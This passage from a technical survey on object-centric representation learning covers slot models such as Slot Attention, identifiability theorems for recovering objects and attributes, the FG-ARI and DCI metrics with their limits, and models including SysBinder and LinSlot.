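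During training, a decoder like IODINE's reconstructs the picture from the slots. The table compares how well the resulting masks match the true objects. The score is the adjusted Rand index, computed only on object pixels. It is 100 if the masks group those pixels exactly as the true objects do and about 0 if the grouping is random. CLEVR6 contains rendered solids, Multi-dSprites contains flat coloured shapes, and Tetrominoes contains Tetris-like pieces. MONet is another slot model from 2019.

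| Model | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | not tested |
| Ordinary network with ordered slots | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

The last row is the most informative, because that model has the same image network but replaces Slot Attention with ordinary layers, which assign each slot a fixed place in the output. (For Tetrominoes, the Slot Attention average leaves out one failed run.)

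*QASA* (2026) describes Slot Attention as a mainstream approach in recent years and lists its main extensions. One of these, DINOSAUR, reconstructs the features that a pretrained vision network computes from an image, rather than the image's pixels, and so works better on photographs.

Competition doesn't guarantee one slot per object. The designer chooses the number of slots in advance, and extra slots may split an object between them. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, merge slots whose shares of the regions overlap strongly. Adding this step to DINOSAUR raised the average overlap between each true object and its best-matching mask from 44.0 to 47.8 per cent on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs, and from 42.4 to 48.4 per cent on the synthetic scenes of MOVi-C. They leave out the adjusted Rand index because it favours masks that lump things together.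 On MOVi-E, merging raised that index from 32 to 64, which they regard as misleading. The near-perfect scores in the table above therefore come from a lenient test on simple scenes.

### Grouping without slots

Rotating features, which Löwe and colleagues introduced in 2023, represent objects without a separate vector for each one. Each feature in the network is a small arrow instead of a single number. The arrow's length encodes how strongly the feature is present, and its direction encodes which object the feature belongs to. Features that point the same way reinforce one another in the next layer, while those that point in different directions affect each other less. In a scene with red at position 0 and blue at position 2, the arrows for "red" and "position 0" would share one direction and those for "blue" and "position 2" another. This binds each colour to its position without fixing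 the number of objects beforehand. To get a separate description of each object, however, one still has to cluster the directions afterwards.

### When reconstruction is enough

Slot models learn to reconstruct pictures, which alone doesn't favour giving each object its own slot. A powerful decoder could draw half of each ball from one slot and the other halves from another. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023), Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues proved the first theorem about when this cannot happen. They assume that the picture is drawn from *K* true slots of equal size by a smooth, invertible generator *f* with two properties.

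The first condition, compositionality, is that within a scene, each pixel is affected by small changes to at most one slot. That slot may differ from scene to scene, since objects move.

The second, irreducibility, is that no slot's pixels can be divided into two groups that carry separate information. The information in a group of pixels is measured by its rank, the number of independent ways the group can respond to small changes in the slot. Take a ball with a position and a colour. The left half has rank 2, because moving the ball and recolouring it change that half in different ways. The right half also has rank 2, and so does the whole ball. Since 2 is less than 2 + 2, the halves share information and the ball counts as one object. If a slot held two balls, each with its own position and colour, the ranks would be 2 for each ball and 4 for both together, so the slot would be reducible.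 A car and its headlights count as one object even if the lights can change colour separately from the body, because both move when the car moves. The body and the lights each have rank 2, but their joint rank is 3.

By the theorem, if a learned model is smooth and invertible and its decoder is compositional, each learned slot describes exactly one true object. Suppose the model spread a ball's description over two slots. Each of the ball's pixels depends on at most one learned slot, so the pixels would fall into two groups that vary independently. Their ranks would add up to the rank of the whole ball, which contradicts irreducibility. A slot can't also describe a second ball, because the learned slots have the same size as the true ones.

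This argument does not require the objects to be statistically independent. Brady and colleagues regard that as an advantage over earlier criteria, since separate objects can be correlated, as when the presence of a coffee cup makes a table more likely.

To test the theorem, they trained 180 models on artificial data with a penalty that is zero only for a compositional decoder:

*C* = Σ<sub>*n*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*<*j*</sub> ‖∂*f*<sub>*n*</sub>/∂*z*<sub>*k*</sub>‖ ‖∂*f*<sub>*n*</sub>/∂*z*<sub>*j*</sub>‖.

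For each pixel and each pair of slots, the penalty multiplies the strengths of the two slots' effects on that pixel. Models with low penalty and low reconstruction error recovered the true slots. Slot Attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder showed the same tendency on pictures of two to four shapes, although they were trained without the penalty.

Those three models had 16 numbers per slot for objects with only five attributes, which breaks the theorem's assumption that the two counts are equal. Some of the extra numbers held information about other objects, which the decoder presumably ignored, so a model can produce clean masks even when its slots do not fully separate the objects.

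### Objects that share pixels

Compositionality fails wherever two objects affect one pixel, as they do in reflections, through glass and at the edge of an object that partly hides another. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, relax it. Their decoder is a sum with one term per slot,

*f*(*z*) = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*z*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>*K*</sub>(*z*<sub>*K*</sub>),

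so two objects may affect the same pixel as long as their contributions add. They proved that an additive decoder that reconstructs every picture recovers the slots, if the true generator is additive too and sufficiently nonlinear, and if the training scenes form one connected set.

Nonlinearity matters because a sum of linear functions of the slots is still such a sum after the slots are linearly mixed, so an additive decoder can fit the images equally well with mixed slots. With a nonlinear generator, this can fail. For example, as a ball moves, the brightness of a pixel rises and falls along a curve. If two learned slots both encoded that movement, the effect of changing one would depend on the value of the other, and an additive decoder cannot produce that dependence.

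Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on pictures of two balls, comparing additive and ordinary decoders that reconstructed the pictures about equally well. When each ball could move only up and down, the recovered heights matched the true ones with a score of 91.5 out of 100 for the additive decoder and 70.6 for the ordinary one. When the balls also moved sideways, the scores were 92.2 and 53.9. In the first test, the training pictures never showed both balls in the upper half. Unlike the ordinary decoder, the additive decoder could still draw such pictures, because it had learned each ball's upper positions separately.

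The theorem doesn't strictly cover IODINE or Slot Attention. Their decoders are not additive, because a softmax makes each slot's mask depend on the scores of all the other slots. An additive decoder also cannot draw one ball in front of another, because the hidden ball would have to stop contributing where the other covers it.

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, put both results on one scale. Their principle is that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. They measure complexity by derivatives:

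- **Order 0:** the two slots never affect the same pixel, as in the 2023 theorem on compositional generators.
- **At most order 1:** every mixed second derivative, ∂²*f*/∂*z*<sub>*i*</sub>∂*z*<sub>*j*</sub> with *i* and *j* in different slots, is zero. This is additivity.
- **At most order 2:** every third derivative that involves both slots is zero. A pixel may then contain a product such as *z*<sub>*i*</sub>*z*<sub>*j*</sub>, for example the brightness of a cylinder times the shininess of the cube that reflects it.

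If different slots interact at most at order *n*, and no slot can be split into parts that interact at most at order *n*, then a model with the same limit on interactions between slots recovers the slots. This has been proved for *n* up to 2, under some further technical conditions, and is conjectured for larger *n*.

These derivatives take too much computation for pictures, so their model uses a substitute. Its decoder is a transformer whose attention weights determine how much each pixel depends on each slot, and a penalty discourages any pixel from depending on two slots. A second penalty, the Kullback–Leibler term of a variational autoencoder, limits the information in the code. The table gives a score that reaches 100 when only one slot affects each pixel. Sprites shows flat shapes that rarely overlap, while CLEVR6 includes shadows and reflections.

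| Penalties | Sprites | CLEVR6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 54.8 |
| On shared pixels | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| On information | 92.8 | 80.3 |
| Both | 95.0 | 83.8 |

Limiting information produced most of the gain. Adding the penalty on shared pixels, the part specific to the theory, helped a little more, but the penalty was unreliable alone. Slot Attention with a decoder that draws each slot separately scored 95.3 on CLEVR6 but failed to reproduce the reflections.

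### Types of mechanistic independence

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) gathers these conditions into one theory. It defines the parts of a scene by how they affect the picture, regardless of how often their values occur. The table gives each of the theory's several types of independence as a condition on two objects.

| Type | Condition | What violates it in pictures |
|---|---|---|
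| D (disjoint) | No pixel responds to both objects | Shadows, reflections, transparency, partial hiding |
| H<sub>2</sub> | The objects' contributions add | Most shadows and reflections, partial hiding |
| H<sub>*n*</sub>, *n* > 2 | All mixed derivatives of order *n* are zero | Less than for H<sub>2</sub>, but too costly to check |
| M (mutual non-inclusion) | The sets of pixels may overlap, but neither contains the other | An object visible only in a reflection |
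| S (sparsity) | Any mixing of the two objects' numbers makes more pixels respond | Heavy overlap |

Type H<sub>*n*</sub> corresponds to interactions of order at most *n* − 1 on the other scale. Type D implies all the other types.

An example with five pixels and one number per object illustrates Type S. Suppose object 1 affects pixels 1, 2 and 3, and object 2 affects pixels 3, 4 and 5, all with equal strength, which makes six responses. If the second number is replaced by one that raises object 1 and lowers object 2, the effects cancel at pixel 3, but pixels 1, 2, 4 and 5 all respond. The new number has four responses instead of three, so the total rises to seven. The description that keeps the objects apart is therefore the sparsest, even though they share a pixel. With one number per object, this result can fail only if objects share more than half of the pixels they affect.

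For each type, Matthes and colleagues proved that a decoder recovers the objects if it reproduces the pictures and satisfies that type's condition, and if no true object can be split further in the same sense. Types M and H<sub>*n*</sub> need extra assumptions. Type S cannot be optimised directly, so they used the 2023 penalty *C* instead. It worked when objects shared few pixels, but training got stuck in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew to 50 per cent.

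Their theory also covers interchangeable objects, which earlier theorems exclude by requiring an invertible generator. It only requires the generator to be invertible near each scene. If two identical balls never overlap, exchanging them changes the description a lot, so the generator meets this weaker condition.

One test used 300,000 pictures of two balls, which ranged in colour from green to red and could be anywhere as long as they didn't overlap. An autoencoder with an additive decoder described each ball with three numbers. For each picture, the scoring used the numbering of the balls that best matched the model's. The score was 99.6 out of 100 over five runs.

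When Matthes and colleagues moved one ball at a time, only one slot changed, except in one sequence, where the code jumped in the middle. Some jump like this is unavoidable when a list describes unordered objects. The reconstructed pictures changed smoothly throughout, so the defect lay in the encoder alone. This is why they define disentanglement by the decoder. They also point out that no model can locate a small ball that is completely behind a large one, because the picture doesn't determine where it is.

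### What a recovered slot contains

All these theorems promise the same thing. For some reordering π of the slots, and some smooth invertible map *h*<sub>*k*</sub> for each object,

*ẑ*<sub>π(*k*)</sub> = *h*<sub>*k*</sub>(*z*<sub>*k*</sub>),

where *z*<sub>*k*</sub> is the true description of object *k* and *ẑ* the learned code. The slot contains everything about its object and nothing about the others, but *h*<sub>*k*</sub> is arbitrary. If a ball slides along a line and its true description is a position *p* and a shade *c*, the slot may hold (*p*, *c*), or (*p* + *c*, *p* − *c*), or something more tangled. Only when each object has a single attribute, like the height of the balls in the first additive test, does recovering the object also recover the attribute. Mansouri and colleagues accordingly call the recovered sets of numbers "disjoint (but entangled)". IODINE's slots did better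 than this in practice, since some of their numbers changed one attribute of one object, but none of the theorems accounts for that.

The same criteria do not help separate attributes, as a calculation (not from these papers) shows for one ball on a black background. If the ball has position *p* and shade *c*, pixel *i* has the value *m*<sub>*i*</sub>(*p*)κ(*c*), where *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is the fraction of the pixel that the ball covers and κ is the ball's brightness. Changing the shade affects every pixel that the ball touches, including the partly covered pixels at the edge, which are the only ones that a small movement affects.

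Position and shade therefore fail every test in the table. They share pixels, which rules out Type D, and the pixels that respond to position lie inside the set that responds to shade, which rules out Type M. Type S fails because adding a little movement to a change of shade affects no additional pixels. The mixed second derivative, *m*<sub>*i*</sub>′(*p*)κ′(*c*), is not zero at the edge, which rules out H<sub>2</sub>, and the higher mixed derivatives do not vanish either.

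These failures make the ball recoverable as one object. If position and shade affected different pixels, the ball would be reducible and would count as two objects under the 2023 theorem. Orthogonality, the criterion that Simon and colleagues use for attributes, is less strict because the products of two effects need only cancel over the whole picture. Brady and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper that interaction asymmetry may not hold for attributes such as an object's horizontal and vertical position, since each would have to interact with itself in a more complex way than with the other.

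The criterion still fails if the pixel values are rescaled. The theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues also covers generators that become additive after a known invertible change to the pixel values. Suppose the ball is a glowing blob whose light fades with distance but never reaches zero. The logarithm of a pixel's value is then log *m*<sub>*i*</sub>(*p*) + log κ(*c*), which is additive in position and shade. But a change of shade adds the same amount to the logarithm of every pixel, so the generator is not sufficiently nonlinear and the theorem does not apply. A model could store log κ(*c*) + *p* in place of the shade and subtract *p* from the logarithm of every pixel in its position term. Its decoder would be additive and would reproduce every picture, but one of its two numbers would mix shade with position.

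## Separating attributes inside each object

A slot can hold everything about one ball and nothing about the others, and still mix the ball's position with its shade. To separate the attributes within each slot, a model needs something extra, such as pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. The two scores researchers use most to check this separation each measure half of the goal.

### What FG-ARI and DCI miss

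The usual score for separating objects is the foreground adjusted Rand index, or FG-ARI. It compares two ways of grouping the object pixels, by true object and by the slot with the largest mask. As *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) explains, it counts the pairs of pixels that both groupings put together or both keep apart, and corrects for chance. Let *T* be the number of pairs of object pixels, *A* the number of pairs within one object, *B* the number within one slot, and *S* the number within both one object and one slot. Then

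FG-ARI = (*S* − *AB*/*T*) / ((*A* + *B*)/2 − *AB*/*T*),

where *AB*/*T* is the value of *S* to expect from chance. Take two discs of ten pixels each, so that *T* = 190 and *A* = 90. With one slot per disc, *B* and *S* are also 90 and the score is 1. If a single slot covers both discs, *B* is 190 and the score is 0. If two slots share one disc evenly and a third slot has the other disc, the score is 0.73.

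Background pixels do not count, so errors that affect only the background do not lower the score, as Rasal and colleagues note. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) describes a model that puts every pixel into one group and still scores 1.0. This can happen when the picture shows a single object, because all the pixels that count belong to that object.

FG-ARI depends only on the masks, so it gives no information about how a slot stores its object. DCI measures how far each number in a code matters for only one attribute, but it does not depend on how the numbers are divided among slots. The table shows three codes for a disc and a square on the ring, with sums and differences modulo 5, assuming that each slot's mask covers exactly the objects that the slot describes.

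| Code | FG-ARI | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| Two slots, (*p*<sub>*D*</sub>, *c*<sub>*D*</sub>) and (*p*<sub>*S*</sub>, *c*<sub>*S*</sub>) | 1 | 1 |
| Two slots, (*p*<sub>*D*</sub> + *c*<sub>*D*</sub>, *p*<sub>*D*</sub> − *c*<sub>*D*</sub>) and (*p*<sub>*S*</sub> + *c*<sub>*S*</sub>, *p*<sub>*S*</sub> − *c*<sub>*S*</sub>) | 1 | 0 |
| One slot, (*p*<sub>*D*</sub>, *c*<sub>*D*</sub>, *p*<sub>*S*</sub>, *c*<sub>*S*</sub>) | 0 | 1 |

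### A probe for both levels

Dang-Nhu (2021), in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, found a way to score both levels from the code alone, without masks. Like DCI, the method gets the importance of each number from a model that predicts the true attributes, called a probe. An ordinary probe fails on slots because their order is arbitrary. Slot 1 may describe the disc in one picture and the square in the next. Dang-Nhu's algorithm therefore alternates between two steps:

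1. Fit the probe to predict every attribute of every object from the slots in their current order.
2. For each picture, try every order of the slots and keep the one that gives the probe the smallest error.

Several rounds produce a table of importances, with a row for each number in each slot and a column for each attribute of each object. Summing the entries that share a slot and an object gives a small table of slots against objects, and summing those that share a position within the slot and an attribute gives a small table of positions against attributes. DCI's entropy formula then gives an object-level score from the first small table and a property-level score from the second.

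The code of sums and differences scores 1 at the object level and 0 at the property level. Another code puts both positions, (*p*<sub>*D*</sub>, *p*<sub>*S*</sub>), in one slot and both colours, (*c*<sub>*D*</sub>, *c*<sub>*S*</sub>), in the other. It scores 1 on plain DCI, because each number encodes one attribute of one object. Its object-level score is 0, because each slot describes both objects equally. Its property-level score is also 0, because the first place means position in one slot and colour in the other, so a high property-level score also requires all slots to share a format. Dang-Nhu proved that if both scores are at least 1 − ε, plain DCI is at least 1 − 2ε.

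The table gives disentanglement scores out of 100, averaged over three training runs on the flat shapes of Multi-dSprites. GENESIS is a slot model that encodes each object's mask separately from its appearance. "Reconstruction only" means training left out the term that limits the information in the code.

| Model | Adjusted Rand index | Object level | Property level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONet | 95 | 52 | 39 |
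| MONet, reconstruction only | 98 | 60 | 29 |
| GENESIS | 85 | 90 | 72 |
| GENESIS, reconstruction only | 96 | 64 | 65 |
| IODINE | 80 | 70 | 37 |
| IODINE, reconstruction only | 75 | 35 | 17 |

GENESIS had the best property-level score despite middling masks, while the model with the best masks had one of the worst scores. Removing the information limit improved the masks of MONet and GENESIS but made attributes harder to separate in all three models. On the rendered solids of CLEVR6, every model's masks had an adjusted Rand index between 90 and 93, while property-level scores ranged from 13 to 47, so comparing the masks would have revealed almost nothing about how those models encode attributes.

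The probe also has drawbacks. Trying every order means testing 120 orders per picture for five slots and 720 for six, and the alternation finds only an approximate solution that depends on a good start. Its orders agreed exactly with a mask-based matching in 62 per cent of pictures, compared with under 1 per cent expected by chance. Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022), in *Neural Systematic Binder*, avoided this approach because they thought that fitting the order and the probe together could be unstable, and that the large table of importances would be slow to build. They instead match each slot to the true object that its mask overlaps best and then compute DCI, so the result again depends on the masks.

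### Learning from single changes

Mansouri and colleagues, who showed why an ordinary encoder fails when objects are interchangeable, also built a model that avoids the problem, Disentangled Slot Attention. It builds on a method by Ahuja and colleagues and, like that method, learns from pairs of pictures in which one attribute of one object changes, here by an offset δ. The training data don't indicate which object changed.

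The model starts from a variant of Slot Attention that pushes each region's shares towards all or nothing, already trained to reconstruct pictures. Small networks, one per attribute, then each reduce a slot of 64 numbers to a single number, and all slots share these networks. Call the resulting short list *ẑ*<sub>*i*</sub> for slot *i* of the first picture and *ẑ*′<sub>*j*</sub> for slot *j* of the second. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus

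min<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> ‖*ẑ*′<sub>*j*</sub> − (*ẑ*<sub>*i*</sub> + δ)‖².

Taking the minimum selects the pair of slots that best fits the change. This pair presumably represents the object that changed, and only it affects this part of the training. In practice, the model starts the second picture's slots from the first picture's final ones, which usually keeps them in the same order, so it only has to compare each slot with the one that started from it. In the main experiments, the model also did not receive the true size of the offset and used a constant of size 0.1 instead.

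Sharing the small networks reduces the number of kinds of change that the model has to observe. For a picture of *k* objects with *d* attributes each, an encoder that outputs one list of *kd* numbers needs offsets in *kd* independent directions, so every attribute of every object has to change at some point. With shared networks, a change in the disc's hue also improves the reading of the square's hue, so *d* directions are enough. Four objects with four attributes each therefore require 4 directions instead of 16. The proof applies an existing theorem about single objects to each object's patch of pixels, and shows that the model recovers the attributes up to order, scale and offset. It assumes that the model has already divided the picture into objects and that no two objects share a pixel.

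In a test with four flat shapes, the slot model came close to perfect scores with 100 training examples. An ordinary image network needed about 100 times as many, even though the shapes carried marks that fixed their order. The theorem accounts for a factor of four in this gap. Some of the rest may come from the first stage of training, in which the slot model learned to reconstruct pictures.

The next table gives the average correlation between true and recovered values when models had to recover all of horizontal position, vertical position, colour, size and rotation. The baseline uses the principal components of ordinary slots trained only for reconstruction, meaning the directions in which those slots vary most.

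| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, Disentangled Slot Attention | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Flat shapes, principal components of ordinary slots | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 3D scenes, Disentangled Slot Attention | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 3D scenes, principal components of ordinary slots | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Unlike the ordinary network's score on unmarked shapes, the score no longer falls as objects are added. Ordinary slots did surprisingly well on flat shapes, perhaps because the attributes varied independently and uniformly. A linear regression trained with labels to predict the true values from ordinary slots scored 1.0 in every setting, so the slots already contained the information in linear form, and the paired pictures mainly helped the model find the right directions. All the scenes had plain backgrounds and at most four objects.

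### Attributes chosen in advance

A designer who knows which attributes matter can reserve a separate part of each object's representation for each one. *Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning* (Majellaro, Collu and colleagues, 2024) does this for shape, texture, position and scale. The model must produce the object's mask from the shape part alone, and the encoder for that part receives a picture that an edge filter has stripped of much of its texture. A second encoder fills the texture part from the original picture. The model computes position and scale, without a learned code, from the average location and the spread of the slot's attention. It shares the name Disentangled Slot Attention with the model in *Learning Global Object-Centric Representations via Disentangled Slot Attention* (2024), which separates an object's lasting identity from what depends on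 the scene.

Another option is to label some of the training pictures. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) did this in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, giving each slot a separate part for each attribute. With labels for 1 per cent of the 70,000 CLEVR pictures, the model named an object's size correctly 88 per cent of the time and its shape 71 per cent. Colour reached only 22 per cent, while guessing at random among CLEVR's eight colours would give about 12. The model needed labels for 15 per cent of the pictures to reach 79 per cent on colour.

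### Blocks and prototypes

Singh, Kim and Ahn's model, SysBinder, uses neither labels nor pairs. It divides each slot into blocks of 128 or 256 numbers, and each block should end up describing one attribute. The model draws random starting slots and repeats three steps:

1. The slots compete for regions of the picture, as in Slot Attention, and each slot averages the regions that it has obtained.
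2. The model cuts this average into segments, one per block, and a separate small recurrent network updates each block from its own segment.
3. It replaces each block with a weighted average of 64 stored vectors, called prototypes. Every block position has its own set, which all objects share.

The third step is a bottleneck because a block can pass on only what its prototypes can express. This makes a block less likely to carry several attributes at once. The restriction is soft, because the weights usually mix several prototypes, and no theorem shows that each block will represent only one attribute.

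To score the result, Singh and colleagues added up the importances of all the numbers in a block before computing DCI. They used three collections of scenes. In CLEVR-Easy, objects differ in shape, position and colour, with eight possible colours. CLEVR-Hard adds size and material and has 137 colours, and CLEVR-Tex covers both objects and background in realistic materials. On CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, SysBinder nearly doubled the disentanglement and completeness scores of earlier slot models. On CLEVR-Tex, all the earlier models failed except SLATE, which also uses a transformer as its decoder.

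Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The earlier models have slots of 64 numbers, and each number counted as a separate part. If a slot spread one attribute evenly over four numbers that encoded nothing else, its completeness for that attribute would be 1 − log<sub>64</sub> 4 = 0.67. Four numbers inside one SysBinder block would score 1, because the block counts as one part. Singh and colleagues also trained IODINE with as few numbers per slot as SysBinder had blocks, and SysBinder still did better.

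Their tests of individual components are more telling. Without the prototypes, the model segmented objects as well as before and its slots were equally informative, but disentanglement and completeness fell sharply. The prototypes therefore help separate attributes but have little effect on separating objects. Replacing the transformer decoder with one that draws each slot separately also lowered both scores. This result is in tension with the theorems on recovering objects, which require decoders that keep the slots' contributions apart. Four blocks were too few for the three attributes of CLEVR-Easy, but eight worked.

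Once a block has specialised in one attribute, one can swap it between two objects and decode the result. Swapping the colour blocks of two objects exchanged their colours and left their other attributes unchanged, even on CLEVR-Tex. Singh and colleagues nevertheless describe the model's absolute performance as far from perfect.

### Attributes that add up

SysBinder discovers objects and their attributes in the same loop. LinSlot, the model of Gandhi and colleagues, finds the slots first and then separates each one into attributes. Its assumption about how a slot is built comes from the linear representation hypothesis in language model research. Under this hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in a model's internal code, so the code for "king", minus "boy", plus "girl", comes close to the code for "queen".

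The assumed process has three stages. For each attribute *j* of object *i*, it picks a concept, such as red, and draws a vector *c*<sub>*j,i*</sub> from a Gaussian cluster around that concept's centre. It then adds up the attributes to make the slot,

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*c*<sub>1,*i*</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>*M*</sub>(*c*<sub>*M*,*i*</sub>) + *b* + noise,

and finally generates the picture from all the slots. If this is right, turning a red object blue adds the same vector to its slot whether the object is a cube or a ball.

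Gandhi and colleagues tested this on slot models trained without any such assumption. They rendered pictures in sets of four. Between the first two, one object changes in one attribute, say from red to blue. Between the other two, a different object changes in the same way. Subtracting the changed object's slots within each pair gives two estimates of the red-to-blue direction, and the cosine of the angle between them should be 1 if slots are exactly additive. For comparison, they measured the cosine between directions that belong to different attributes.

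| Scenes and slot model | Same change, different objects | Different attributes |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy, Slot Attention | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| CLEVR-Hard, Slot Attention | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| CLEVR-Tex, SLATE with small changes | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| MOVi-C, CODA (a diffusion model) | 0.22 | 0.10 |

A cosine of 0.66 is an angle of about 49 degrees, so the slots are only roughly additive. But the gap between the columns is consistent, and adding an estimated direction to a third object's slot changed that object's attribute in the decoded picture. The evidence is much weaker on MOVi-C, whose scenes have natural backgrounds. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to slots that split or merge objects.

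The directions for one attribute also occupy few dimensions. In the 64-dimensional slots that Slot Attention learned on CLEVR-Easy, the effective number of dimensions was about five for colour, four for shape and six for position. On CLEVR-Tex, two of the main directions for position corresponded roughly to horizontal and vertical movement.

The identifiability theorem concerns the second stage alone. Given the slots, it recovers the blocks up to their order, a rescaling and a shift, under three conditions:

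- Each *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is piecewise affine.
- All the blocks of an object together have no more numbers than its slot.
- No attribute has as many concepts as two other attributes multiplied together. If one attribute had two concepts, another three and another six, a block with six clusters might hold either the third attribute or a mixture of the first two.

The trained models don't meet the second condition, since they have 8 or 16 blocks of 192 numbers each but slots of only 192. The assumption that the slots are fixed is a larger gap, because the theorems on recovering objects determine each slot only up to an arbitrary smooth invertible map, and most such maps destroy additivity. The two kinds of theorem therefore don't combine to guarantee that attributes can be recovered from pictures, and Gandhi and colleagues leave such a guarantee to future work.

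LinSlot first trains a slot model alone. It then freezes the decoder and adds a module in which the blocks compete for different projections of the slot, with prototypes as in SysBinder. A penalty keeps each slot close to the sum that its blocks produce. On CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, LinSlot had higher disentanglement, completeness and FG-ARI than Slot Attention, the modified SLATE and SysBinder, and its results varied less between runs. On CLEVR-Tex, it matched the best model on disentanglement and completeness. Its informativeness was lower on the two harder datasets, but a variant whose decoder takes the blocks directly as input removed this difference.

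The ablations again show that separating objects well does not guarantee separating attributes well. The full method scored 0.97 on disentanglement, 0.73 on completeness and 0.91 on FG-ARI. When slots and blocks trained together from the start, disentanglement fell to 0.85 and completeness to 0.60. When the decoder also learned only from slots taken directly from the picture, not from slots rebuilt from blocks, disentanglement fell to 0.76, yet this version had the highest FG-ARI, 0.93. One variant collapsed in training. Removing the recurrent network and the small network that refine the blocks made almost no difference, whereas SysBinder had depended on its recurrent network.

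LinSlot does not explicitly model the background or properties of the whole scene, such as lighting and style, and treats them as noise. It also samples each object's attributes independently of the other objects, so it cannot describe interactions between them.

### Translations and the colour circle

If the vectors for position and those for colour lie in separate subspaces, a change of colour alters only the colour part of an additive slot, as the symmetry definition of Higgins and colleagues requires. The subspaces need not be at right angles, but they must not overlap. If both attributes moved the slot along the same line, the slot would store only a mixture of the two.

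However, adding a direction translates the code, while the linear definition requires multiplying it by a matrix. Translations suit attributes such as size, where repeated steps in one direction never lead back to the start, but not hue, for the same reason that the codes of CCI-VAE did not capture the wrap-around. If every "next colour" step added the same vector, five steps could return to the first colour only if that vector were zero, and then all five colours would have the same code.

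Disentangled Slot Attention has this problem because it adds an offset to a single number. The list of hues could not include both 0.0 and 1.0, since these are the same colour but the model would treat them as a full unit apart. Mansouri and colleagues therefore chose hues that avoid this and kept rotation within 45 degrees.

LinSlot's assumption is less restrictive because it does not require "next colour" to be a single translation. The step from red to yellow can add one vector and the step from yellow to green another. The colours can even be at the corners of a regular pentagon, in which case "next colour" is a rotation by 72 degrees and the slot contains the circle code of the linear definition. But the vector that takes red to blue then works only for red objects. If the corners are at distance 1 from the centre, adding this vector to a green object gives a point at distance 2.6, which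 does not represent any colour. A rotation by 216 degrees, which is three steps of "next colour", correctly takes red to blue and green to red.

LinSlot's assumptions do not favour the pentagon over any other arrangement of the five colours, and the measurements cannot show whether slots contain a pentagon. Gandhi and colleagues compared changes between the same two values, such as red to blue on a cube and red to blue on a ball, and these changes would match in any additive arrangement. Detecting a circle would require comparing successive steps around the hues to check whether the direction turns by the same angle each time.

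## Whether separated representations help later tasks

Separated representations are meant to help a later model, such as a classifier or a robot's controller, learn from fewer examples, handle unfamiliar combinations, and reason better about a scene. In the doctoral thesis *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, Dittadi (2022) noted that researchers had mostly tested for these benefits on toy images and had rarely examined generalisation thoroughly. He applied attribute representations to a new robotics dataset, studied how pretrained representations affect robots in unfamiliar conditions, and tested object representations on scenes unlike those in training. Later tests are stricter, and their results differ for attributes and objects.

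### Unseen combinations of attributes

On the ring, one could train a model on purple objects at positions 0 to 3 and other colours at position 4, then show it a purple object at 4. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind on more than 5,000 image classifiers, all trained on labels. They found that the strictness of the test matters a great deal once there are three or more attributes.

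Suppose the objects on the ring also vary in size. A mild test leaves only small purple objects at position 4 out of the training data, which still covers every pair of values, including purple at 4. A strict test leaves out all purple objects at position 4. A model that has merged colour and position into one attribute can pass the mild test but not the strict one. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most classifiers got nearly everything right on the mild tests but did poorly on the strict one.

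Networks with a separate subnetwork for each attribute beat the best ordinary design by 21 percentage points on average, but they needed 300 to 600 per cent more weights. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore built Attribute Invariant Networks, which keep only the first layer and the final read-out separate and share all the layers in between. These networks need only 6 to 16 per cent more weights. The table gives the percentage of strict test pictures for which a network named every attribute correctly. I-RAVEN is a set of visual puzzles.

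| Network | I-RAVEN | MPI3D | CLEVR | Cars3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ResNet-18) | 11 | 42 | 25 | 34 |
| Attribute Invariant Network | 66 | 54 | 54 | 44 |
| One subnetwork per attribute | 76 | 71 | 54 | 47 |

The name comes from a condition close to the symmetry definition, that the prediction of one attribute should not change when a group acts on another. The design does not guarantee this condition. Camposampiero and colleagues prove only that an error in naming the colour never adjusts the shape encoder's weights, which follows from keeping those weights separate. So the results are good evidence that separate processing helps when every attribute is labelled, although roughly half the answers on CLEVR and Cars3D were still wrong. They don't show whether a code learned without labels would help.

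### Decoders that mix the attributes again

Codes learned without labels have done worse. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) reports that standard disentangled models have an extremely limited ability to handle new combinations, and that object-centric models do better, even on new combinations of one object's properties. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation unclear.

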